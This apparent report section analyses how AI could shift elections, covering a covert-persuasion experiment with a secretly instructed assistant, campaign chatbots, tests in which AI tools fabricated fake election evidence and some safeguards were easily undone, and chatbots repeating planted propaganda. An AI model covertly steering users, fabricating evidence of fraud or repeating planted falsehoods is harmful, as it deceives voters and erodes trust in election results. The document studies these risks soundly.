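Subtracting the other side's gain gives the net shift in vote share. The margin moves by twice as much, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives one to the other. Since the three numbers are multiplied together, an AI that persuades everyone it talks to still won't change the result if it reaches very few voters.

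### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to have a political conversation, so they cannot measure how often people have such conversations on their own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. Its motivating example was an episode in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were hard to miss, but a company could instead tell its chatbot to steer users gently, and they might never notice.

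The researchers built their own AI assistant, with web search and voice features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have one conversation, at the end of the eight weeks, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, and about four in five did.

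| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no question, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error for the yes-or-no question | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny. On the yes-or-no question about a UBI of $1,500 a month, the covert effect was indistinguishable from zero. The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive as eight weeks of covert argument.

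### Why 40% never encountered the topic

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. The assistant could raise UBI only when a conversation gave it an opportunity, and people mostly used it for other things. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested some economic topics to chat about. This nearly doubled the share who had encountered UBI, but 40% of the covert group still never did. The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of that group's conversations overall.

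It would have had even fewer openings with other political subjects. The researchers picked UBI partly because people often ask about money and work, which came up in 4.5% of conversations. Immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

The assistant rarely made its case, but that explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did hear the case was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings later heard the case more than twice as often as those whose chats had offered few, but their views moved no further. The covert message probably contained too little information. The sentences that mentioned UBI came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one. This fits the earlier evidence that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of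 information.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it less during the experiment, and they trusted it as much as the control group did. The threat of losing customers would also do little to deter a government that supplied the only assistant people could use.

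### What the results would mean for a vote

If a campaign's chatbot has an overt conversation with 5% of voters just before they vote, and each conversation has the 21-point effect measured in the experiment, the campaign's side gains about 1 point of vote share (5% × 21) and the margin moves by about 2 points. If half the electorate uses an assistant that covertly favors one side, with an average effect of 1 point per user, the share moves by 0.5 points and the margin by 1. That average includes people in the covert group who never encountered the topic, so the second example assumes only that half the electorate uses the assistant.

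There are several reasons to think the overt figure is too high for a real election:

- Few politicians talk about UBI, so many people have no firm opinion of it. Voters know far more about the candidates in a presidential race. In the 2024 *Nature* experiment, chatbots moved Americans' support for Harris or Trump by only about 3 points. If that meant three changed votes per hundred conversations, reaching 5% of voters would shift the share by only 0.15 points.
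- A person can change her mind about a policy and still vote for the same party. The example fits a referendum better than a contest between candidates.
- The researchers counted neutral answers as votes against UBI. A supporter who became unsure therefore counted as a changed vote, although in a real election she might stay home or go back to her old view.
- The chatbot argued against each person's existing view. A campaign that talked to voters at random would spend perhaps half its conversations on people who already agreed with it, and would need to reach 10% of the electorate to get the same gain.

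The covert figure could be too high or too low. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the added economics stories created openings for persuasion that ordinary use would not. But participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the assistant for only a month before the persuasion began. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade, or slant its answers on many topics at once. Velez and colleagues note that outside auditors could detect a broad slant more easily, by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

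### How many voters talk to AI about elections

The 2026 US midterms give some idea of how many voters AI could reach. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, found that 8% of American adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. About half of adults use chatbots for something. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) reported a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more people probably saw the AI summaries above Google's search results, and a survey question about chatbots may not count them.

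The 8% is more than the 5% in the example, but looking something up is very different from having a long argument with a persuasive chatbot. In Bode and Groome (2026), *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, the political scientist Jonathan Nagler reports that between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of the political queries were requests for facts, such as the election date, and far fewer were requests for a judgment, such as whom to vote for. Velez and colleagues cite lower figures from Anthropic for its chatbot Claude. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

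These few conversations would be a company or government's best chance to steer voters, because the user has already raised the subject. However, people who discuss politics with a chatbot probably follow it closely, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

### Campaign chatbots and AI advertising

Campaigns can also start the conversation. In 2026 a growing number texted voters and let AI handle the replies, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some only ask what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one. He told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard.

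NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* reports figures from companies that sell these systems. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and it had reached about half that number when NPR spoke to its chief executive. Vector Political said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. At that rate, a campaign in a state with a million voters would need to send about five million texts to have conversations with 5% of them. Many recipients already dislike political texts, including a woman in Cleveland who sometimes got five a day and told NPR they made her "super, super annoyed".

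These numbers come from the sellers and do not show how many voters changed their minds. The people who reply may also be mostly supporters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that chatbots are also a risk for campaigns, because they can give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse.

AI reached far more people through advertising. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, which had cost at least $19.7 million, or about 1% of advertising spending in congressional and governors' races (2026, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By mid-October, the total had reached $137 million (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*) across 220 ads (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated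 Ads*). Campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads in the previous election cycle, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The true total is probably higher, because the researchers can miss subtle, unlabeled uses of AI.

The spending shows how fast campaigns adopted AI, but it is weak evidence that AI changed votes. A video made with AI is still an advertisement, and advertisements usually change few votes. AI makes them cheaper and lets a campaign show its opponent in scenes that never happened, but viewers still cannot ask questions or get answers to their particular doubts. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar case about the 2024 elections, arguing that mass persuasion is hard whatever the technology, that campaigns struggle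 to reach the voters they want, and that people's circumstances influence their votes more than AI content does.

### The penalty for using AI

Voters may also judge a campaign more harshly for using AI to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would come from a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

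On seven-point scales, people rated contact by AI as less acceptable than contact by a human, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Telling people that the contact aimed to persuade them had similarly negative effects. It also increased their sense that the campaign threatened their freedom to make up their own minds, by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, compared with 0.19 and 0.27 for contact by AI.

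However, people were just as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human. The penalty therefore may not reduce the number of conversations much, although a campaign could lose goodwill among people who only hear that it uses AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description, and people might react differently to a real message on their phones. They found no sign in either country that the penalty for AI and persuasion together was larger than the sum of the separate penalties, although they had expected this. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures.

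Fear of a backlash made campaigns cautious about using AI in 2025, but PolitiFact saw signs in 2026 that this was changing. Disclosure rules could make a backlash harder to avoid. NPR reported that North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message if a voter is talking to a virtual assistant. Without such rules, campaigns have a reason to keep quiet, and the companies selling these systems told NPR that their clients were reluctant to go public.

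### Whether the effect lasts until the vote

Velez and colleagues planned to survey their participants again after four weeks but dropped the survey because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows how long the 21-point effect of the overt conversation lasted. The best clue is a side test they ran before the main experiment, in which the assistant made the case for social media to people who were paid to discuss it. Three weeks later, 60% of the effect in that test remained.

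The table applies this figure to the campaign that reaches 5% of voters, along with the longer-term figures from the *Nature* study of voters and the 2026 British experiments:

| When the conversations take place | Effect left | Shift in vote share (points) | Shift in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before voting | All | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| Three weeks before | 60% | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| A month before | About a third | 0.35 | 0.7 |
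| Ten months before | 14% | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The percentages come from different experiments on different subjects, so the table gives only a rough idea of how fast the effect fades. Conversations would count most in the last few days before an election, but every rival also wants voters' attention then, and many Americans vote weeks early.

Covert persuasion may fade quickly too. In the UBI experiment, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, nearly three times the average effect. It was 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This is only weak evidence that covert persuasion works best at the last moment, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the data. People who talk about the economy on a given day may also differ from others.

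### Whether the other side can match it

If both campaigns reach 5% of voters with equally persuasive chatbots at the same time, each shifts about 1 point of vote share toward its own candidate, and the net shift is zero. Thousands of people may have changed their minds, but in opposite directions. Campaigns have long canceled out much of each other's advertising in the same way.

The two sides' campaigns rarely cancel out exactly. If one side reaches 5% of voters and the other 3%, the first still gains about 0.4 points. If both reach 5%, but one reaches them on the eve of the vote and the other a month earlier, the later campaign gains about 0.7 points.

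Republicans used AI much more than Democrats did in the 2026 campaigns. Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the AI ads, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using AI to make ads, analyze data and find small donors, while Democrats held back. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that worries about AI's environmental footprint and its effect on workers make it a harder sell among Democrats.

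Still, Democrats could buy much the same tools, and some did. An advantage that comes from one party's reluctance can disappear within an election cycle if that party starts losing because of it. But if an incumbent controlled AI that was much more persuasive than anything her rivals could buy, or could secretly instruct the assistant that most voters use, her rivals would have no equivalent to offset her gain. If they did not know what she was doing, they also could not warn voters.

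### Whether the total exceeds the margin

Some elections are so close that even a small effect could decide them. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. He would have lost if 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore. Changing that many votes would take about 1,300 conversations at a rate of 21 changed votes per hundred, or about 9,000 at three per hundred. Vector Political alone held more than twice the higher number in part of 2026. In 2020, Joe Biden carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined, and without them he would only have tied in the Electoral College. Reversing all three results would have taken about 100,000 well-targeted conversations at the higher rate or 700,000 at the lower one.

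AI persuasion could plausibly decide a very close election with effects no larger than those already measured. Velez and colleagues say that even an effect as small as the one they measured for covert persuasion could matter in such a race. But bad weather or a confusing ballot paper could also decide an election when the margin is a few hundred votes. A campaign can't know in advance exactly where a few thousand conversations will be enough, so it would have to spread its effort over many places where they make no difference.

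An incumbent would find it much harder to keep winning elections she would otherwise clearly lose. To overturn a 10-point margin, she would have to move the vote share by 5 points. At 21 changed votes per hundred conversations, her chatbot would have to talk to almost a quarter of the electorate just before the vote, with no reply from the other side. At three per hundred, even a conversation with every voter would not be enough. Covert persuasion at the measured strength would move the margin by only 2 points, even if the whole electorate used her assistant.

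A small, permanent advantage could still weaken the losers' reasons to accept defeat. In a made-up example, two parties are equally popular, and the margin between them varies from one election to the next with a standard deviation of 8 points. If exclusive access to AI gives one party an extra 2 points every time, the other's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 40%. In Fearon's formula, a 40% chance is just enough for a party to keep accepting elections if it has an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth. If the advantage were 10 points, the other party's chance of winning an election would fall to about 11%, and it would have little reason to wait for the next one. An advantage that large would require AI that persuades voters far more strongly, or reaches far more of them, than anything researchers have measured.

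## How AI could discredit or corrupt the institutions that confirm a result

An incumbent who cannot win enough votes could try to change what people believe about the count. The public learns who won and whether the count was fair from election authorities, courts, news media and observers. An election is a public signal of the incumbent's popularity only if people trust these institutions. Each institution also gives a loser a different reason to concede.

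| Institution | What it supplies | Why a loser becomes more likely to concede |
|---|---|---|
| Election authorities | One official count | She and everyone else can see how many people voted against her |
| Courts | A final ruling on disputes | She runs out of legal grounds for staying, and can tell her supporters that she tried |
| News media | Fast, wide reporting of the result | Her opponents know that she lost, and know that the others know |
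| Observers | An independent check for fraud | She cannot easily accuse her rival of cheating or hide her own |

### Sound but distrusted, or corrupted but trusted

After the 2020 presidential election, officials in Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won the state. Many of Donald Trump's supporters still believed that Democrats had stolen the election. Georgia's election authorities were reliable but distrusted, and this kind of distrust is hard on the people who run elections. About 30% of American election officials report threats, abuse or harassment in surveys by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. The center's vice president, Lawrence Norden, gave that figure in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

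An institution is corrupted when what it tells the public no longer depends on the truth. Its staff may be dishonest, or someone may have deceived or hacked them. From July 2025 to October 2026, about a dozen news outlets published articles by journalists whom Iranian operatives had invented. Readers had no reason to doubt the bylines, so they still trusted the outlets even though the outlets had been corrupted in this small way.

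A corrupted election authority or court would be far more serious. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in chatbots' answers about elections led to pages that the Trump administration had removed from the websites of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. He did not know what chatbots would do if agencies that people used to trust began publishing falsehoods.

An incumbent who has lost an election benefits when people distrust a sound institution, because her opponents can no longer be sure that others accept the result. If the institution is corrupted but people still trust it, it can falsely declare her the winner and face little protest. Urging citizens to trust the authorities helps in the first case but makes the second worse, so citizens need ways to check the count for themselves.

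### When people can ignore false evidence

False evidence does less harm if people learn to discount it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 2% of a country's elections involve serious fraud. Before AI, convincing footage of ballot stuffing appeared after half of the fraudulent elections and 1% of the honest ones. A voter who saw such footage should have put the chance of fraud at about 50%. Now suppose that anyone can make the footage, so it appears after 98% of fraudulent elections and 95% of honest ones. The same voter should now put the chance at just over 2%, almost the same as if she hadn't seen it.

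If voters adjust in this way, fakes can't discredit an honest election. If they keep reacting as they used to, then after almost every honest election they will think there was an even chance of fraud. But adjusting also means that real footage of fraud no longer convinces anyone, which helps an incumbent who cheats. The lasting damage from each kind of manipulation therefore depends on whether people can discount the false evidence without also discounting true evidence that they need.

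### Fabricated evidence of fraud

Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers tested whether popular AI tools would make false evidence about elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced some convincing fakes. The images included someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Some tools added government seals and real officials without being asked. When the researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for making more fakes, most refused, but Grok wrote them.

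Many of the safeguards were easy to undo. Runway, an image and video generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, but Gemini put them back on request. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version then removed the mark.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of the companies behind six image generators had made real safety improvements when the researchers repeated the image tests in October. OpenAI had closed the gap between its two versions, and ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini's images no longer had a visible watermark. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

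These tests measured what the tools would make, not how many voters would believe it. In October 2024, the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that few deepfakes had had the impact people feared and that most viewers treated them more like memes than evidence. People therefore learn to discount some fabricated footage, though probably more slowly when it confirms what they already suspect. Fabricated footage doesn't change the vote count, but it makes genuine footage from observers and voters less useful.

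### Real evidence dismissed as fabricated

Once people know that AI can fake evidence, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. The Decoder's *ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian influence operation suspended by OpenAI* noted this danger in 2024, although the operation it described had attracted little response. That August, Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's arrival at an airport near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so the claim was easy to disprove.

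Only one witness may have filmed a secret act of fraud. If the incumbent calls the video a fake, the public may have no second recording to compare it with. False denial directly worsens the public's information by removing true evidence, and people cannot protect themselves by becoming more skeptical, because skepticism is what makes the denial believable.

Evidence is harder to deny if others can check it against an independent record. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, the opposition published scanned tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines. Officials called them forgeries, but the sheets carried machine-printed codes and the signatures of polling station staff, and outside experts who examined them concluded they were genuine. Nicolás Maduro stayed in power anyway, which shows that good evidence is not enough to remove an incumbent who can survive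 protests.

Chatbots are a poor way to check whether an image is real. When the Brennan Center researchers showed chatbots the fakes the researchers had made, most got the answer wrong, even about images the chatbots themselves had generated. Some made up events that the images supposedly showed or credited the images to real photographers, Norden told Hendrix. Most of the mistakes he described made fakes look real, which helps people pass off false evidence more than it helps them deny real evidence. Still, a voter checking a genuine photograph cannot rely on a chatbot's answer either.

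In August 2026, a California law began requiring AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools generate. Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) found that most chatbots did not check for them. The exception was Gemini, which read the labels, identified AI-generated images better as a result, and also told users to seek other evidence. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also found that chatbots misjudged AI-generated images. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

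### False reports in trusted outlets

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed the Iranian operation, which it named "Bogus Bylines". The operatives used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize publications on international affairs. Langmoen, in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, reported that some of the outlets were American.

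One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody has published how many people read the articles. The operatives also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. They evidently had more success using an outlet's reputation than posting from unknown accounts.

The articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and the operatives posted more of them after war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The same method could put a false report of fraud into a newspaper, though these articles did not concern vote counts. Russia had already used this method, placing articles under a false name in real news sites in 2016 and recruiting unwitting freelance journalists in 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns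 New Credibility*. OpenAI concluded that AI had only made some of the work easier.

False reports published by news outlets do more than anonymous posts to make the news less reliable. Readers can't check most stories, so they go by the outlet's name. If they learn that an outlet printed fakes, their only protection is to trust it less, even when it is right. A dozen small outlets could not mislead a country about a national result that hundreds of newsrooms report independently. A false story about one county would be more dangerous, because only one local newspaper may cover the count there.

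### Chatbots that repeat planted claims

James Talarico was the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas in 2026. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be his former student accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. The real former student said he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). More than 850,000 people viewed the video within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

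Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim to researchers from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated the claim and cited pages that did not mention it. The 850,000 views measure only the video's reach on X. Nobody knows how many voters asked these AI tools about Talarico or what they were told.

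The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the failure to a "data void", a period when people are searching for a new claim that reliable sources have not yet covered. A chatbot that searches the web then finds mostly the claim itself. A voter who doubts a false video may ask a chatbot about it and take the answer as independent confirmation, although the answer came from the same video.

Propagandists can also fill such voids deliberately. The Moscow-based Pravda network runs about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently more to influence AI models and search engines than to attract readers. In a March 2025 test that Lawfare describes, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. In January 2026, NewsGuard found that 11 AI tools repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots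 would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Those stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had time to answer many of them before the test.

Chatbots also do well against familiar falsehoods about elections. The Brennan Center researchers posed as people who believed that officials had rigged voting machines or that noncitizens were voting in large numbers. All six chatbots rejected every theory, even when the researchers pressed them. But one in three answers contained a factual error, and half had either a factual error or a bad citation. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

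Norden is somewhat reassured that stories about election fraud rarely change. A new rumor about a polling place usually repeats an old theme that chatbots can already address, such as ballots arriving after the polls close. That helps less if the rumor comes with a new video. Planted claims therefore make chatbots' answers less reliable mainly in the first hours after they appear, and voters could learn to discount what chatbots say about breaking news. But after a close election, people decide whether to accept the result during those hours.

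### Chatbot accuracy on voting questions

Wrong answers from AI about when, where or how to vote could affect the count itself by keeping some people from voting. An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which Bode and Groome describe, found accuracy rates of 92% to 95% for most answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

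*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, rated 29% of answers to ordinary English questions as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. But 16% were only incomplete or unclear, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter, so its results are closer to the previous test's than the 29% figure makes them look. Models differed widely. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* judged half of all answers inaccurate, although they used different questions and standards.

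If 8% of adults asked a chatbot one question about voting, and 12% of the answers were misleading, about 1% of adults would have received a misleading answer. Most of them would have found the right date or polling place elsewhere. Random errors would also affect both parties' voters. The chatbots' lower accuracy in Spanish is more worrying because it could reduce turnout in one group of voters, which would make a close result a slightly less accurate measure of what the whole electorate wanted.

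### Floods of complaints

Election officials have to investigate complaints within days, and AI makes complaints very easy to write. In 2022, election offices across the United States received a wave of nearly identical requests for voting records after the businessman Mike Lindell encouraged his followers to send them. Officials could recognize those requests as copies, but AI could write thousands of complaints that each name a different polling place and describe a different incident. This is still a scenario, and no case of it has been measured in 2026.

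Suppose an election office can investigate 50 complaints a day and must certify the result in 14 days, so it can investigate 700 in total. If it receives 10,000, of which 20 are genuine, and can't tell them apart, it will on average find one or two of the genuine ones. Officials can't simply ignore the rest, because any of them may be true and the law may require an answer. A flood of complaints therefore makes the genuine ones harder to find. It could also delay the result, leaving citizens without a fixed date on which they all learn who won. Officials could use AI to sort complaints, but Bode and Groome report that many lack the access, skills and time to use it well.

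### Whether fear of AI does more harm than AI

Another view is that warnings about AI have damaged trust in elections more than AI itself has. The evidence from 2024 fits this view quite well. In a Pew poll cited by Greene et al. (2025), 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI-made false information in that year's campaign. Yet PolitiFact found that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the federal response to a hurricane. Fear can also have consequences. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential vote over suspected online manipulation.

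Critics accept that deepfakes did little in 2024 but dispute what others conclude from that. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*, C.J. Robinson cites a European report that found AI content in elections in eleven countries and called it a "pollution" of information, a gradual harm that would not be visible in any single fake. Precautions prompted by fear of deepfakes may also have prevented some of the damage. Greene et al. note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Companies had jointly promised that year to protect elections from AI, but Norden said in August 2026 that he could no longer find the website with their agreement.

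The 2024 evidence shows that people feared AI more than its effects then justified, but not that this fear reduced their trust in the results, as the claim requires. The Talarico case also makes 2024 a weaker guide to later elections. But the worry about fear is justified for general warnings, because telling voters that any video might be fake makes them doubt real ones too and gives a cheating incumbent an excuse. A warning that a particular video is fake, with an explanation of how anyone can check, doesn't have these effects.

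### A narrow defeat followed by false proof of fraud

Suppose an incumbent loses the decisive state by 4,000 votes out of two million. That night, a video appears of an election worker repeatedly feeding the same stack of ballots through a scanner, adding 5,000 votes for the incumbent's rival. In a forged memo, the election office seems to admit it.

1. **The first day.** Reporters have not yet found the worker, and chatbots repeat the story because they find nothing else. Neither courts nor paper can stop the claim this early.
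2. **The official check of the count.** Over the next few days, officials compare the number of votes counted with the number of people who signed in to vote. If the video were real, there would be about 5,000 more votes than voters. The numbers match, which satisfies people who trust the officials.
3. **The recount.** Scanning a ballot twice does not create a second piece of paper. If the video were real, a hand count would find 5,000 fewer votes than the machines did. It finds the same number, give or take a few. Both parties' representatives can watch, so people do not have to take the officials' word for it.
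4. **The court case.** The incumbent sues anyway. The judge asks who recorded the video, where and when, and wants a witness to answer under oath. The incumbent must also show that the fraud involved enough votes to change the result. She can do neither, and the court rejects her case.

Paper ballots would stop this claim at the third step, and the court would stop its legal use at the fourth. Norden told Hendrix that almost every American voter now leaves a paper record, with Louisiana as the main exception. According to the Brennan Center, states also require backups, such as preprinted ballots and paper voter lists, in case technology fails.

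If the forged memo claimed instead that 5,000 ineligible people had voted, a hand recount could not disprove the claim, because their ballots would look like any others. Officials would have to check the voter rolls, and the court would have to insist on the names of the alleged ineligible voters. A close election may not leave enough time for this. In 2000, the US Supreme Court ended Florida's recount partly because the state had run out of time.

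The incumbent could still refuse to leave after losing in court. In the earlier example, the leader expected 85% of likely protesters to turn out and would leave if she expected more than 40%. For her to stay, the fake video would have to keep more than half of the expected crowd at home, or somewhat fewer if a smaller crowd frightened others away. Likely protesters are mostly her opponents, who have the least reason to believe a video that helps her. But the video could also give soldiers and officials who already support her an excuse to obey her.

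All four steps depend on sound institutions. If the incumbent's allies controlled the ballots and the courts, they could alter the paper ballots to match the video and then confirm the fraud. Hackers could also create confusion before any recount. Whelan (2026) points out in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent* that election offices depend on computers for voter rolls, vote counting and the websites that publish results. If hackers made a website show the incumbent ahead on election night, a count of the paper ballots would still give the correct result days later, but her supporters would see the correction as an attempt to steal the election.

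## What is lost when AI replaces officials who could refuse orders

An incumbent who has lost at the polls and in court can stay in office only if other people keep working for her. Police have to clear the streets, soldiers have to guard the ministries, and clerks have to keep collecting taxes and paying salaries. If she wants to claim that she won, election staff have to change the figures or keep quiet about them. In January 2021, Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Trump's margin of defeat in the state. Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, declined.

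Few people refuse an order as openly as that. Officials more often delay, ask for instructions in writing, do the job badly or tell a journalist. These tactics make governments frustrating to run, and officials can also use them against a legitimate successor. But because officials can resist in these ways, a leader who wants to break the law needs many willing helpers.

### South Korea's martial law crisis

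President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on December 3, 2024. The opposition had won that year's parliamentary election by a landslide, though Yoon had not lost a presidential election. Troops went to the National Assembly, which can vote to end martial law, and to the National Election Commission. Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun said they went to the commission to assess whether alleged fraud in the parliamentary election needed investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024).

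Several officers and officials got in the way. The legal scholar Yoomin Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes these cases:

| Order | Who resisted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fly troops to the Assembly | Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled Seoul's airspace | Refused passage three times because nobody would clearly state the purpose |
| Remove lawmakers from the Assembly | Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Told troops not to cross the bridge that leads there |
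| Seize the election commission's servers | Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Objected that the search would violate the constitution |
| Help set up a joint command room with the police | Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Help arrest politicians | Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Did nothing, because the order made no sense to him |

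The refusals to let the helicopters into the airspace delayed them by 40 minutes, so they did not reach the Assembly until 23:40. By 01:02 enough lawmakers had arrived to vote to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The vote alone might not have been enough, since an earlier president ignored such a resolution in 1952, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

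The troops sent to the election commission stalled. Lee Gi-heon, an opposition lawmaker, said that a commander had beaten a major who balked at the order and forced him onto the bus. When the soldiers arrived, some of them passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store. Lee's party stood to benefit from this account, but the soldiers did leave without taking any servers.

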